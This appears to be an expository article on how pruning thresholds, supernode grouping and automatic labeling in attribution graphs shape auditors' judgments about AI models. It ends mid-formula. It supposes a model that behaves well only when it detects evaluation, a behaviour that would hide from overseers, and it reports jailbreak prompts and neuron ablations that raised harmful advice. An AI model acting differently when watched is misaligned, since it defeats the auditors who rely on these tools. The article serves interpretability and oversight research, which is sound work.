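# How Display and Thresholding Choices in Explanation Graphs Affect Human Judgments About AI Models

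## Explanation graphs and the choices behind their display

An explanation graph is a diagram meant to explain how an AI model produced an output. Its nodes represent parts of the model or its input, and its edges represent their effects on one another. Researchers draw these graphs because AI models learn their inner workings from data, so even the people who build a model mostly do not know how it arrives at a given answer. The full graph is too large to read, even for a prompt of a few words, so software removes the weaker effects, and people group, label and arrange the rest.

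The readers of these graphs include auditors, evaluators and developers who must decide whether a model is safe to use. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an auditor who can inspect a network directly is more likely to find rare errors with serious consequences. But if the software has removed a small effect that bears on safety, the reader may reach the wrong conclusion.

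### One sentence, explained

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small research model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model continued with "basketball", to which it gave a probability of 65%. Explaining that answer requires attributions, which are numbers that measure how much one part of the input or model contributed to another part or to the output.

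Attributing the answer directly to the words of the prompt would skip every step between "Jordan" and "basketball". The model's neurons are poor units for describing those steps, since a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, instead trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using features. A feature is a unit of internal activity that a trained tool, here the second network, has found, and it often matches a concept a person can name, such as Michael Jordan or basketball. The imitation is incomplete, so an error node stands for whatever activity the second network could not express in features.

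An attribution graph combines these pieces for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each edge has an attribution, which is the source's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.3, the edge's attribution is 0.6. A negative weight gives a negative attribution, which lowers the target's input. The attributions on the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a display that omits an edge omits a definite part of that sum.

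In the Jordan graph, Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favor naming a sport, which raise the probability of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raise the probability of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Researchers call a small subgraph like this a circuit when they claim it carries out a particular behavior.

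The usual way to test this claim is ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. When the researchers ablated either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group, the score for "basketball" changed a great deal, while the other group changed comparatively little. This is the expected result if the two paths run in parallel.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. A graph can end in the right output and still be unfaithful, because the imitation network may reach "basketball" through different computations from the original model's. Sharkey and colleagues list two further standards for judging circuits. Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes, and completeness means that it leaves out no important ones. Pruning removes nodes and edges that fall below a cut-off, which helps make a circuit minimal but can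 make it incomplete.

Over-trust means relying on a model or an explanation more than its accuracy warrants. A reader might conclude from a tidy Jordan diagram that language models look up an athlete's sport before naming it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost the same prompt with the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. The model guessed "Pickleball".

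### Three kinds of display

Attribution graphs of language models are the displays most relevant to the overseer's problem, but their developers acknowledge that they are incomplete. Anthropic (2025) said they "(partially) reveal" a model's steps when it released software for making them, and Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

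An older family of displays explains graph neural networks, which are models whose input is a network, such as a molecule or a circle of friends. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives another basketball example, in which a hypothetical model predicts from a social network that a person will take up basketball. The explanation keeps only a few of that person's friends, who enjoy ball games. The nodes in this graph are people and the edges are friendships, and both belong to the model's input, whereas the features in an attribution graph belong to the model's own processing.

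GNNExplainer looks for the small subgraph that carries the most information about the prediction. It maximizes H(Y) − H(Y | subgraph), where H measures uncertainty and Y is the prediction. H(Y) is fixed for a trained model, so this means finding the subgraph, within a size limit, that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. There are too many subgraphs to try one by one, so the software learns a mask that gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, then deletes the edges with low values. Other explainers define importance differently. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes one that seeks the fewest edges that keep the output close to the original, and another that displays the weights the model assigns to its connections.

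Saliency maps are pictures that mark which regions of an input mattered to a model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "basketball", the map may highlight the ball or the floor of the court. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of these maps and reports, among other findings, that the maps led people to agree with wrong predictions.

There is some reason to expect the same of graphs. Saliency maps and graphs both start from attributions and emphasize the strong ones, and a reader of either can go from "this explanation looks sensible" to "the model is right". But a saliency map usually lies over a picture that the reader can see whole, so unmarked regions stay in view, while a pruned node leaves no trace. The reader of a map also knows what a basketball looks like and can check the marked region against the photograph, but nobody has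 that kind of independent knowledge of a feature labeled "say a sport". On the other hand, a graph shows intermediate steps, which give a careful reader more to question. Agreeing with one prediction is also a narrower judgment than deciding that a whole model is safe. Findings about saliency maps therefore suggest hypotheses about graphs, but it is not obvious whether graphs would sway readers more or less.

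Ying and colleagues argue that saliency methods suit graph neural networks poorly, partly because an edge may matter only in combination with another path. Their objection is to how these methods calculate importance, and it doesn't address how people read the result.

### From computation to picture

The maker of an explanation graph must choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, what to merge, how to label the result, how to show strength, and whether to let readers see what was removed.

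The first choice is what to measure, because no later setting can restore an effect that nobody measured. Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, so the edges in their graphs show what information moved but not why. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active on the text after "(B)" but did not show how the model had singled out 1945. Newer graphs fill part of this gap. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now supports graphs with attention nodes, which it draws as triangles.

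Explanation graphs also omit inactive features by default. In a chat setting, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active when a user asks about Michael Batkin. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers the Jordan question partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, which a graph of active features does not show.

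The threshold decides which effects appear in the graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) offers two versions, one that keeps every edge above a fixed value and one that keeps a set share of the total. Explainers for graph neural networks often keep only the k highest edges in the mask, as *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes. Thresholds for attribution graphs are commonly based on influence, the total strength of all paths from a node to the output. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to balance preserving important paths against keeping the graph a manageable size.

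The same two figures, 0.8 and 0.98, are the defaults in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of a software package. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead uses node thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4. For one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 shrinks the graph from 236 nodes to 27. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes the underlying trade-off as one between compactness and completeness.

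The pruning method matters as well as the number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), whose graphs use pieces of the model's weights as nodes, shows a graph of 6 parts for "The princess lost her crown" and one of 160 parts for "The prince lost his crown", each produced by a different pruning method. Because the prompts also differ, the method's effect can't be separated from the prompt's. Still, a reader who saw only the first graph would think the computation was much simpler than a reader who saw only the second.

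Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so people merge features into supernodes, each shown as a single labeled box. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put all three in one box because only the initial D matters to the acronym. By contrast, their box for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

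People also choose what to include at this stage. Simplified diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior such diagrams explain. Lindsey and colleagues call their own diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

Readers rely on labels to interpret the boxes in a graph. A person or a language model proposes each label after reading passages on which the feature is active, and both sometimes get it wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums that end in 5. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that an older automatic method labeled "citation numbers", although it predicts that the next token will be "8". In the princess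 graph, the automatic label of one part leaves out its role in predicting object pronouns such as "her", the word the graph is meant to explain. Automatic labeling can also involve its own threshold. In *ADAG* (2026), software highlights only the tokens above a cut-off for the language model that writes the descriptions, and the quality of the descriptions varied with the rule for setting that cut-off.

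Designers also choose how to show the strength of an edge. They can make stronger edges thicker or darker, or draw all surviving edges alike. If all edges look alike, an effect just above the threshold looks equal to the strongest one, while an effect just below it looks like zero. When features are merged into supernodes, the strength of an edge between two supernodes doesn't belong to any single pair of features. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as a weighted average over the features in the receiving supernode. A node's position can also carry meaning. In the graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, a node's height reflects the longest path that leads to it from the prompt, not its layer in the model.

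Displays also differ in whether readers can see what was removed. A printed diagram shows only what was kept. Lindsey and colleagues publish interactive graphs beside their diagrams, but these are pruned too, and the researchers tagged some nodes of interest so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. Lin explains that Neuronpedia users can set the pruning themselves, save a subgraph and share it by link. A second reader may therefore start from someone else's selection. Neuronpedia's file format has a field for the default threshold, but the field is optional.

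### How pruning could mislead an overseer

Lindsey and colleagues warn of a very significant likelihood that their present method would miss important safety-relevant computation. Their warning covers every gap in the method, including error nodes and unexplained attention. For pruning in particular to cause a wrong safety judgment, four claims must all hold:

1. An effect that is relevant to safety falls below the threshold.
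2. That effect matters to the model's behavior.
3. The reader takes its absence from the picture as absence from the model.
4. No other test catches the mistake.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being evaluated. The model has a feature for "this is a test", but the feature has little influence on the model's answer to the auditor's prompt, so the software removes it from the graph. The removal is harmless if the feature does not affect the answer to any prompt. If it does, the auditor may still remember that the graph is partial and reserve judgment. An auditor who concludes that the model has no such feature may still discover the mistake through another test, such as comparing the model's answers with and without signs of an evaluation, or strengthening and weakening features directly, which Neuronpedia allows from within its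 graph interface.

The probability that every claim in the chain is true equals the probability of the first claim multiplied by the probability of each later claim given those before it. It cannot exceed the probability of the least likely claim. The overseer may also reject a safe model if an effect that restrains harmful behavior has been pruned from the graph.

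## How a pruning rule decides what is drawn

An effect's absence from the graph can mislead an overseer only if the software removes the effect. Whether it does depends on how it scores effects and where it sets the cutoff. This section explains the pruning rule that Ameisen and colleagues published. The open-source package circuit-tracer, which also runs inside Neuronpedia, applies the same rule.

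### From edge weights to influence

The rule starts from the attributions on the edges of the full graph and has six steps.

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Its entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes from node s.
3. Compute B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. B adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes.
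4. Take the rows of B that belong to the candidate outputs and average them, weighting each output by its probability. Every node now has one influence score.
5. Sort the nodes from most to least influential and keep them from the top until their running total reaches 0.8 of all influence.
6. Score the edges between the surviving nodes and keep the strongest up to 0.98 of the total.

A higher threshold therefore keeps more of the graph.

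To illustrate the first four steps, suppose a single output receives 6 from feature P and −2 from feature Q. The absolute values are 6 and 2, so P's share is 0.75 and Q's is 0.25. If Q also supplies a quarter of P's input, it also affects the output through P, with a strength of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Q's total influence is then 0.25 + 0.19, or about 0.44.

The matrix formula does this for all nodes at once. The matrix A holds the one-step paths, A² holds the two-step paths, and so on, and B is the sum A + A² + A³ + …. The sum ends because a feature can affect only later stages of the computation, which limits the length of every path. Since (I − A)(I + A + A² + …) = I, inverting I − A gives the whole series, and subtracting I removes the zero-step paths, leaving B.

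Another way to picture the score is as a random walk that starts at the output and moves backward through the graph, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the chance that the walk passes through it.

Because the rule uses absolute values, a feature that lowers the output scores as highly as one that raises it by the same amount. This helps an overseer, since a feature that suppresses a harmful answer isn't pruned just because its effect is negative. But influence isn't the same as net effect. If all of P's inputs in the small case are positive, removing Q would add 2 to the output directly and subtract 1.5 through P, a net change of 0.5. The rule adds the sizes of these two effects, even though they nearly cancel in the model. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero, which would remove Q's direct effect. They also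 found that influence predicts the effect of ablating a feature better than simpler scores do.

The weighting by probability matters more for safety. Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.98 and begins to comply with probability 0.02. A feature that feeds only the compliant answer cannot have an influence above 0.02, however completely it controls that answer. The software described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) may give the feature no influence at all. By default, it explains the ten most likely outputs, or the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability, whichever set is smaller. Here the refusal alone passes 95%, so the compliant answer would get no node. Users can choose other outputs to explain, including the difference between two of them, but they have to know which output they are worried about.

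A threshold of 0.8 also doesn't mean that exactly 80 percent of the influence is kept. The running total is a share of all the influence scores added together, and a path that runs through several nodes adds to the score of each one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say only "very roughly speaking" that the threshold sets the percentage of influence kept. This could matter in one of their examples, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate imitation network for each layer of the model, the graph contained a path of seven consecutive features that all stood for Copenhagen. With their preferred network, whose features can act on all later layers at once, the path collapsed into features of the first layer. In the longer graph, the same path adds to the scores of all seven features, so one concept takes up seven places near the top of the ranking and other features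 are more likely to fall below the cut.

In the last step, the software scores an edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's own influence. An edge into a minor node can therefore disappear even if it is that node's main input. The software also normalizes the weights again before it scores the edges. If node pruning has removed the sources of 70% of a feature's input, the remaining 30% is rescaled to 100%, and the edge scores don't reflect the loss.

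The default thresholds, which the researchers call arbitrary, typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruned graph may still have tens of thousands.

### Where the cut falls

Suppose six features are the only direct inputs to an output, and their shares of the influence on it are 0.48, 0.26, 0.11, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the first two features, which total 0.74, because adding the third would bring the total to 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three, because adding the fourth would bring the total to 0.91.

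Now suppose that the last three features all respond to signs that someone is testing the model, each to a different wording. If the software prunes first, it removes all three at either threshold, and the reader sees no sign of the concept. If someone merges them first, they form a node of 0.15, which ranks third. At 0.9 the software keeps the merged node (0.48 + 0.26 + 0.15 = 0.89) and drops the feature with 0.11. Both graphs have three nodes and follow the same rule at the same threshold, but only the graph with the merged node would alert an auditor to the concept.

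Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph and then group what is left, as do the automated methods described below. A concept that the tool has split among many features is therefore more likely to be pruned than a concept held in one. Such splitting is common. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Features also became more specialized as the imitation network grew. A larger network captures more of the model's computation, but it may also split a concept into features that each fall below the pruning threshold.

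The example assumes that software drops the node that would carry the total past the threshold, as the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues does for nodes. For edges, the same pseudocode keeps the edge that crosses the threshold. Under that rule, three of the six features would remain at 0.8 and four at 0.9. In a graph of hundreds of nodes, a difference of one node will rarely matter.

The threshold level matters a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one prompt, which asks for the acronym of an invented organization, at four threshold levels. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's important nodes that comes from displayed features rather than from error or pruned nodes.

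| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. At the default threshold, the loss per node has already begun to rise. These figures come from a single prompt, and later sections consider how much graphs change with the threshold on other prompts. The completeness score also doesn't show what kind of information was removed. A drop of 0.13 could mean losing a concern about testing or a hundred features for punctuation.

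The same threshold can also keep very different numbers of nodes in different graphs. At 0.7, the acronym graph has 27 nodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, keep about 585 features at the same setting. Those graphs come from a different model and use a separate imitation network for each layer. So an auditor who reads "pruned at 0.7" in a report learns little about how much of the graph is shown.

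Current software uses the same node threshold, 0.8, but different edge thresholds. The documentation of *circuit-tracer* (version 0.5.0) gives defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, with a limit of 7,500 features. The example code of Hanna and colleagues uses 0.8 and 0.95. An example request for Neuronpedia's graph server uses 0.8 and 0.85, with at most 5,000 features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, generated their graphs through Neuronpedia with the same values. Pruning removes edges that carry about 2% of the total edge score at 0.98 and about 15% at 0.85. Two people using standard settings can therefore see the same nodes with different edges between them.

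The caps on features also limit what is drawn, separately from the pruning threshold. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute only part of the graph. The software starts at the output, follows the most influential nodes backward and stops after exploring a set number of them. It treats the unexplored nodes as errors. Readers cannot recover an unexplored node by changing the pruning threshold afterward, because the software never computed its inputs.

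### Supernodes and summary diagrams

After pruning, people group features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues have no fixed method for this. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts or features that have similar effects or edges. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They did not try to measure how coherent the groups are and left readers to judge. They describe the manual grouping as labor-intensive and likely to lose information.

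The boxes in a summary diagram look alike regardless of how many features they contain. In the graph for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym the model completes with "DAG", the supernode for saying a word that begins with D contains six features, while the one for saying A in the second place contains only one. When the researchers reversed the activity of that single feature, the output barely changed, and they saw an effect only after making the intervention five times as strong.

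The final diagram is drawn by hand from the pruned graph and shows the parts that Ameisen and colleagues believe are most noteworthy. They did not measure its sufficiency (how much of the model's behavior it accounts for) because it omits "boring" parts on purpose, and those omissions would lower the score. This is a fair reason, but without a score the reader can't tell whether the diagram leaves out anything important. The researchers suggest comparing families of similar prompts and setting aside the features that appear in all of them. This would at least replace a judgment about what is boring with a rule that others could check.

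Birardi and Paulo report scores for another hand-made diagram, a graph on Neuronpedia for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The annotator pinned 21 features in five supernodes. This selection has a completeness score of 0.70, the same as the acronym graph at the default threshold. Its replacement score, the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through displayed features, is only 0.30. When Birardi and Paulo's software grouped 458 features of a graph for the same prompt, the completeness score was 0.83 and the replacement score was 0.53.

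The annotator may have picked the right features despite the low replacement score. Birardi and Paulo took graphs for the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified the features from the Dallas graph to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 38 states with the human selection and 40 with the automatic one, but for at most 6 when they chose features purely by influence, even with about 100 features. They counted a state as a success if any of several variants of the intervention worked, which raises the totals, but the gap is large. A few well-chosen features can be enough to steer an answer even when the graph omits most of the computation that normally produces it. A feature with a high influence score may not represent the concept a reader cares about.

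### Automated grouping and labeling

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Several groups automated the work in 2026, and their methods add new cut-offs.

*ADAG*, from researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Transluce, uses a model's own neurons instead of trained features. It applies a fixed minimum instead of a running total. A neuron stays in the graph only if its attribution exceeds 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely outputs. This rule is even more likely to drop a concept that is spread across many neurons. It would remove a hundred neurons that each contributed 0.4%, although together they would account for 40%.

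The software then builds two profiles for each surviving neuron. The input profile records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. For every pair of neurons, the software measures how similar their input profiles are and how similar their output profiles are, counts negative similarities as zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, where an ordinary average would give 0.6. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions score zero, so they are unlikely to end up in the same box. Putting them together would hide a conflict inside the model. With 64 groups, 0.0% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a standard clustering algorithm.

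The researchers still made some choices by hand. They set the number of groups to 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of medical prompts. Their main diagram for the Dallas question shows only the 50 strongest edges and omits any group left without an edge. The full version contains many weak groups, mostly about other states and their capitals.

The medical prompts show how much effect a small group of neurons can have. They contain a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do, which here is to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers to the base prompt. When the researchers switched off a group of 13 neurons that the software had labeled "pills safety redirect", that share rose to 88%. Incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, so the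 intervention did some general damage. But the 13 neurons evidently helped prevent harmful advice, and a diagram without them would mislead readers about why the model usually gives safe advice.

To label a group, ADAG marks the words that contributed most to its activity and has a language model describe the pattern. A second language model reads only the description and predicts the contributions. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For eight groups that people had assembled earlier, an expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.78 on average and the automatic ones 0.77. For effects on the output, the expert's descriptions scored 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. The software had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 attempts for each group. The scores also measure how useful a description is to another language model,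 which may differ from its usefulness to a person.

Marking words also requires a threshold, and the researchers tested two ways of setting this one. The first uses the highest percentile that still leaves at least k different pieces of text marked. The second uses the k-th highest value in the whole dataset. They tried both with k equal to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The percentile method with k = 1, which marks very little, gave the best descriptions. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 also helped substantially. The test concerned only the text given to the describing model, and the 0.5% cut-off that decides which neurons get a label stayed at its default.

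*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a simpler method, in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a short description of each feature left after pruning. The model then forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to those groups in batches of 50, and merges, renames or drops groups. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a dense one.

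The researchers tested the software on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as recalling Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. In 97 cases, it produced a group of features for the intermediate step. In two, it missed features that were in the pruned graph. In the last, the pruned graph contained no such feature, so no annotator, human or automatic, could have found one. The questions were simple and the researchers knew what to look for, which is seldom true in a safety audit.

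They also compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick, from ten features, the one that belonged to it. It chose correctly 93% of the time for automatic groups and 67% for human groups. This test favors the software, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the judge has to match. In a second test, the judge had to identify passages of text on which a group's features were active, and it scored 83% for automatic groups and 82% for human groups. Neither test measures how many of a graph's features are grouped. The software grouped about 208 features per graph, roughly a third of those that had survived pruning. The final cleanup removed about 43 features from their groups, and both scores went up slightly.

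The language model's written instructions determine what it removes. It must leave grammatical features ungrouped and drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. It also must not name groups after the prompt's format, such as "fill-in-the-blank", because the instructions treat format as separate from the reasoning. These rules are sensible ways to make the graph readable for a question about Dallas. But a model that behaves differently under evaluation might detect an evaluation from these same features of format, and an annotator following the instructions could discard them as noise. The researchers present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and the instructions suit that purpose better than they suit an audit.

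The same tools can be used to select which graphs a person reads. In a trial, the researchers annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting each graph was, and reviewed 10 by hand. Two of the 10 seemed worth reporting. This screening makes it practical to look for surprises in large numbers of prompts, but a concept that survives all the pruning within its graph can still go unseen if nobody reads that graph.

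Birardi and Paulo use explicit rules instead of a language model's judgment. Their software tests each feature on a few related prompts and sorts it by fixed cut-offs. For example, a feature counts as a single-word detector if its activity peaks on that word in at least 80% of the prompts. The software leaves features with an inconsistent role or name out of the groups, called supernodes. In the Dallas graph, it placed 458 of 1,182 features in supernodes. Explicit rules let anyone trace why a given feature was left out and change the rule responsible. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that they did not measure how sensitive the groups are to the cut-offs.

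### What is missing before pruning begins

Even a threshold that kept every node would leave things out, because some of the model's computation never enters the graph.

Inactive features are one example of what a graph leaves out. The networks of Ameisen and colleagues have up to 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph is possible only because it omits the rest, but those include the suppressed "can't answer" features that help explain the Michael Jordan answer. A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph. To find such features, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an unfamiliar name, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. An overseer with a single worrying answer and no second prompt to compare it with would have a harder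 time finding them.

The graphs also don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, the reason is that "Aunt" came just before it. Older methods could explain this case, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that theirs might be a step backward here.

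Pruning can remove a node that matters, because the influence scores leave out whatever a node does by directing attention. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has very little measured influence on the output. The researchers suspect that it mainly directs attention, which their edges do not measure. If such a node falls below the threshold, readers can't distinguish it from a node that doesn't matter. Newer graphs on Neuronpedia that include attention nodes, using methods from the research group OpenMOSS, address part of the problem.

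Error nodes also leave gaps. The largest network trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to reproduce a sizable part of the model's activity, with a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. An error node feeds other nodes but has no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. The researchers could usually still find something interesting on ordinary prompts. They also tried a request for malware that would find and steal passwords, disguised with scrambled letters and mixed capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

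They did not find this surprising, since the prompt was unlike the text they had used to train the imitation network. But the result is awkward for an overseer, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose, and the graph is likely to be least informative for those prompts. A low completeness score would at least give a warning. Raising the threshold would not help, because the missing steps were never in the graph.

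## Tests of whether the discarded effects matter

An influence score is an estimate, so an effect with a low score may still matter to the model's behavior. Researchers can check the estimate by ablating features in the model itself.

### The case for pruning

Ameisen and colleagues ran this check on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activity of each later feature changed. They then compared these changes with each feature's influence on each later one, as computed from the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Pairs with a stronger influence in the graph therefore tended to show larger changes in the model.

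The pairs that matter most for pruning have little influence in the graph but a large ablation effect in the model. The researchers found relatively few of these in the three examples they plotted. They also report that the tenfold cut in nodes generally reduces completeness by only 20%.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, provide further support from two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They kept a fixed number of the features active on a prompt, dropped the rest, and measured how far the output moved from the original model's. Keeping the 100 features that their method ranked highest preserved the output about as well as keeping 4,000 picked at random, so a good ranking is useful to someone who can study only 100. They estimate that having language models describe and evaluate 100 features for one Llama prompt would cost $2.35, against about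 $98 for every active feature.

But an audit looks for exceptions, so even "relatively few" can matter. A correlation of 0.72 means that the two rankings share only about half of their variance (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The check is also easier to pass than it looks, because Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed here too. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication, using the same weights that define the edge in the graph. They acknowledge that experiments of this kind are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects. The experiments are a real test only of indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third.

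The 0.72 figure also comes from interventions that covered only the feature's own layer and the next two. In a separate test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the version of it that the graph describes, then compared the results. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graph is a less reliable guide to effects that pass through many layers.

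When the experiment holds attention fixed, it leaves out the effects that features have by directing attention, as the graph does. Both can therefore make a feature look unimportant when it matters in this way.

### Why a low score can be wrong

Ablating features one at a time also leaves open what would happen if several disappeared together, as they do in pruning.

The simplest problem is that small effects add up. Suppose a model's score for refusing a request is 3 points higher than its score for complying, and 40 features each add 0.1 to the refusal score. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 2.9, so the model still refuses, but removing all 40 lowers the refusal score by 4 points, so the model complies. Each feature has a low influence and a small ablation effect, so all 40 would count as correctly ranked in the check by Ameisen and colleagues, even though a graph without them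 would omit the reason for the refusal.

Other parts matter only in combination. Suppose a model refuses requests about someone else's password, but not requests about the user's own password or about other things that belong to someone else. If separate features represent the two conditions, removing either one ends the refusal, so ablation identifies both. But some methods score a part by restoring it to a run where the relevant parts are missing. Restoring either feature alone doesn't bring back the refusal, so each scores zero.

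Ablating features one at a time can miss features that back each other up. Suppose that either of two features, A and B, is enough to produce a refusal, and that a refusal counts as 1 and no refusal as 0. With both features present, the result is 1. Removing only A leaves it at 1, because B remains, so A's ablation score is 1 − 1 = 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason. Removing both changes the result to 0, so their joint effect is 1. A rule that discards parts with no ablation effect would discard both features.

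| Intervention | Refusal needs both parts | Either part is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | Refusal disappears | Refusal remains |
| Remove both parts | Refusal disappears | Refusal disappears |
| Restore one part after removing both | No refusal | Refusal returns |

Influence can handle some backups better than ablation does. If A and B are both active and contribute equally to the refusal, the influence rule divides the credit between them, and both may remain after pruning. Someone who then checks the graph by ablating A may see no change and wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. But if B becomes active only once A is ablated, an ordinary graph has no node for B. Ameisen and colleagues mention that inactive parts of the model might correct for an ablation and dampen its effect.

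Chen and colleagues found signs that backups are common. On an average prompt, Llama had about 4,190 active features, but only about 255 changed the output when the researchers intervened on them one at a time. For Gemma, the figures were about 5,190 and 185. They attribute the gap to redundancy and to other parts of the model compensating for the intervention.

Some features with no measurable effect on their own still mattered. On one task, the researchers kept the 400 Llama features that ranked highest in these single interventions. Those 400 usually included every feature with a measurable effect, but the output was still far from the original, with an error of 1.19. When the researchers chose 400 features by estimated contribution instead, the error was 0.53. Much of the improvement must have come from features with no detectable effect alone. Some of these may be backups, and others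 may have effects too small to detect individually.

### Rescuing parts that fall below the threshold

The standard method of Chen and colleagues estimates each feature's contribution separately. It runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version of that prompt, then multiplies the change in each feature's activity by the feature's estimated effect on the output. This is fast, but it can undervalue a feature that matters mainly in combination with others.

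Their second method, FAP-Synergy, takes another look at features near the cut-off. For each one, the software samples eight features that are safely above the cut-off and measures how well each pair works together:

Synergy(A, B) = M(A, B) − M(A) − M(B)

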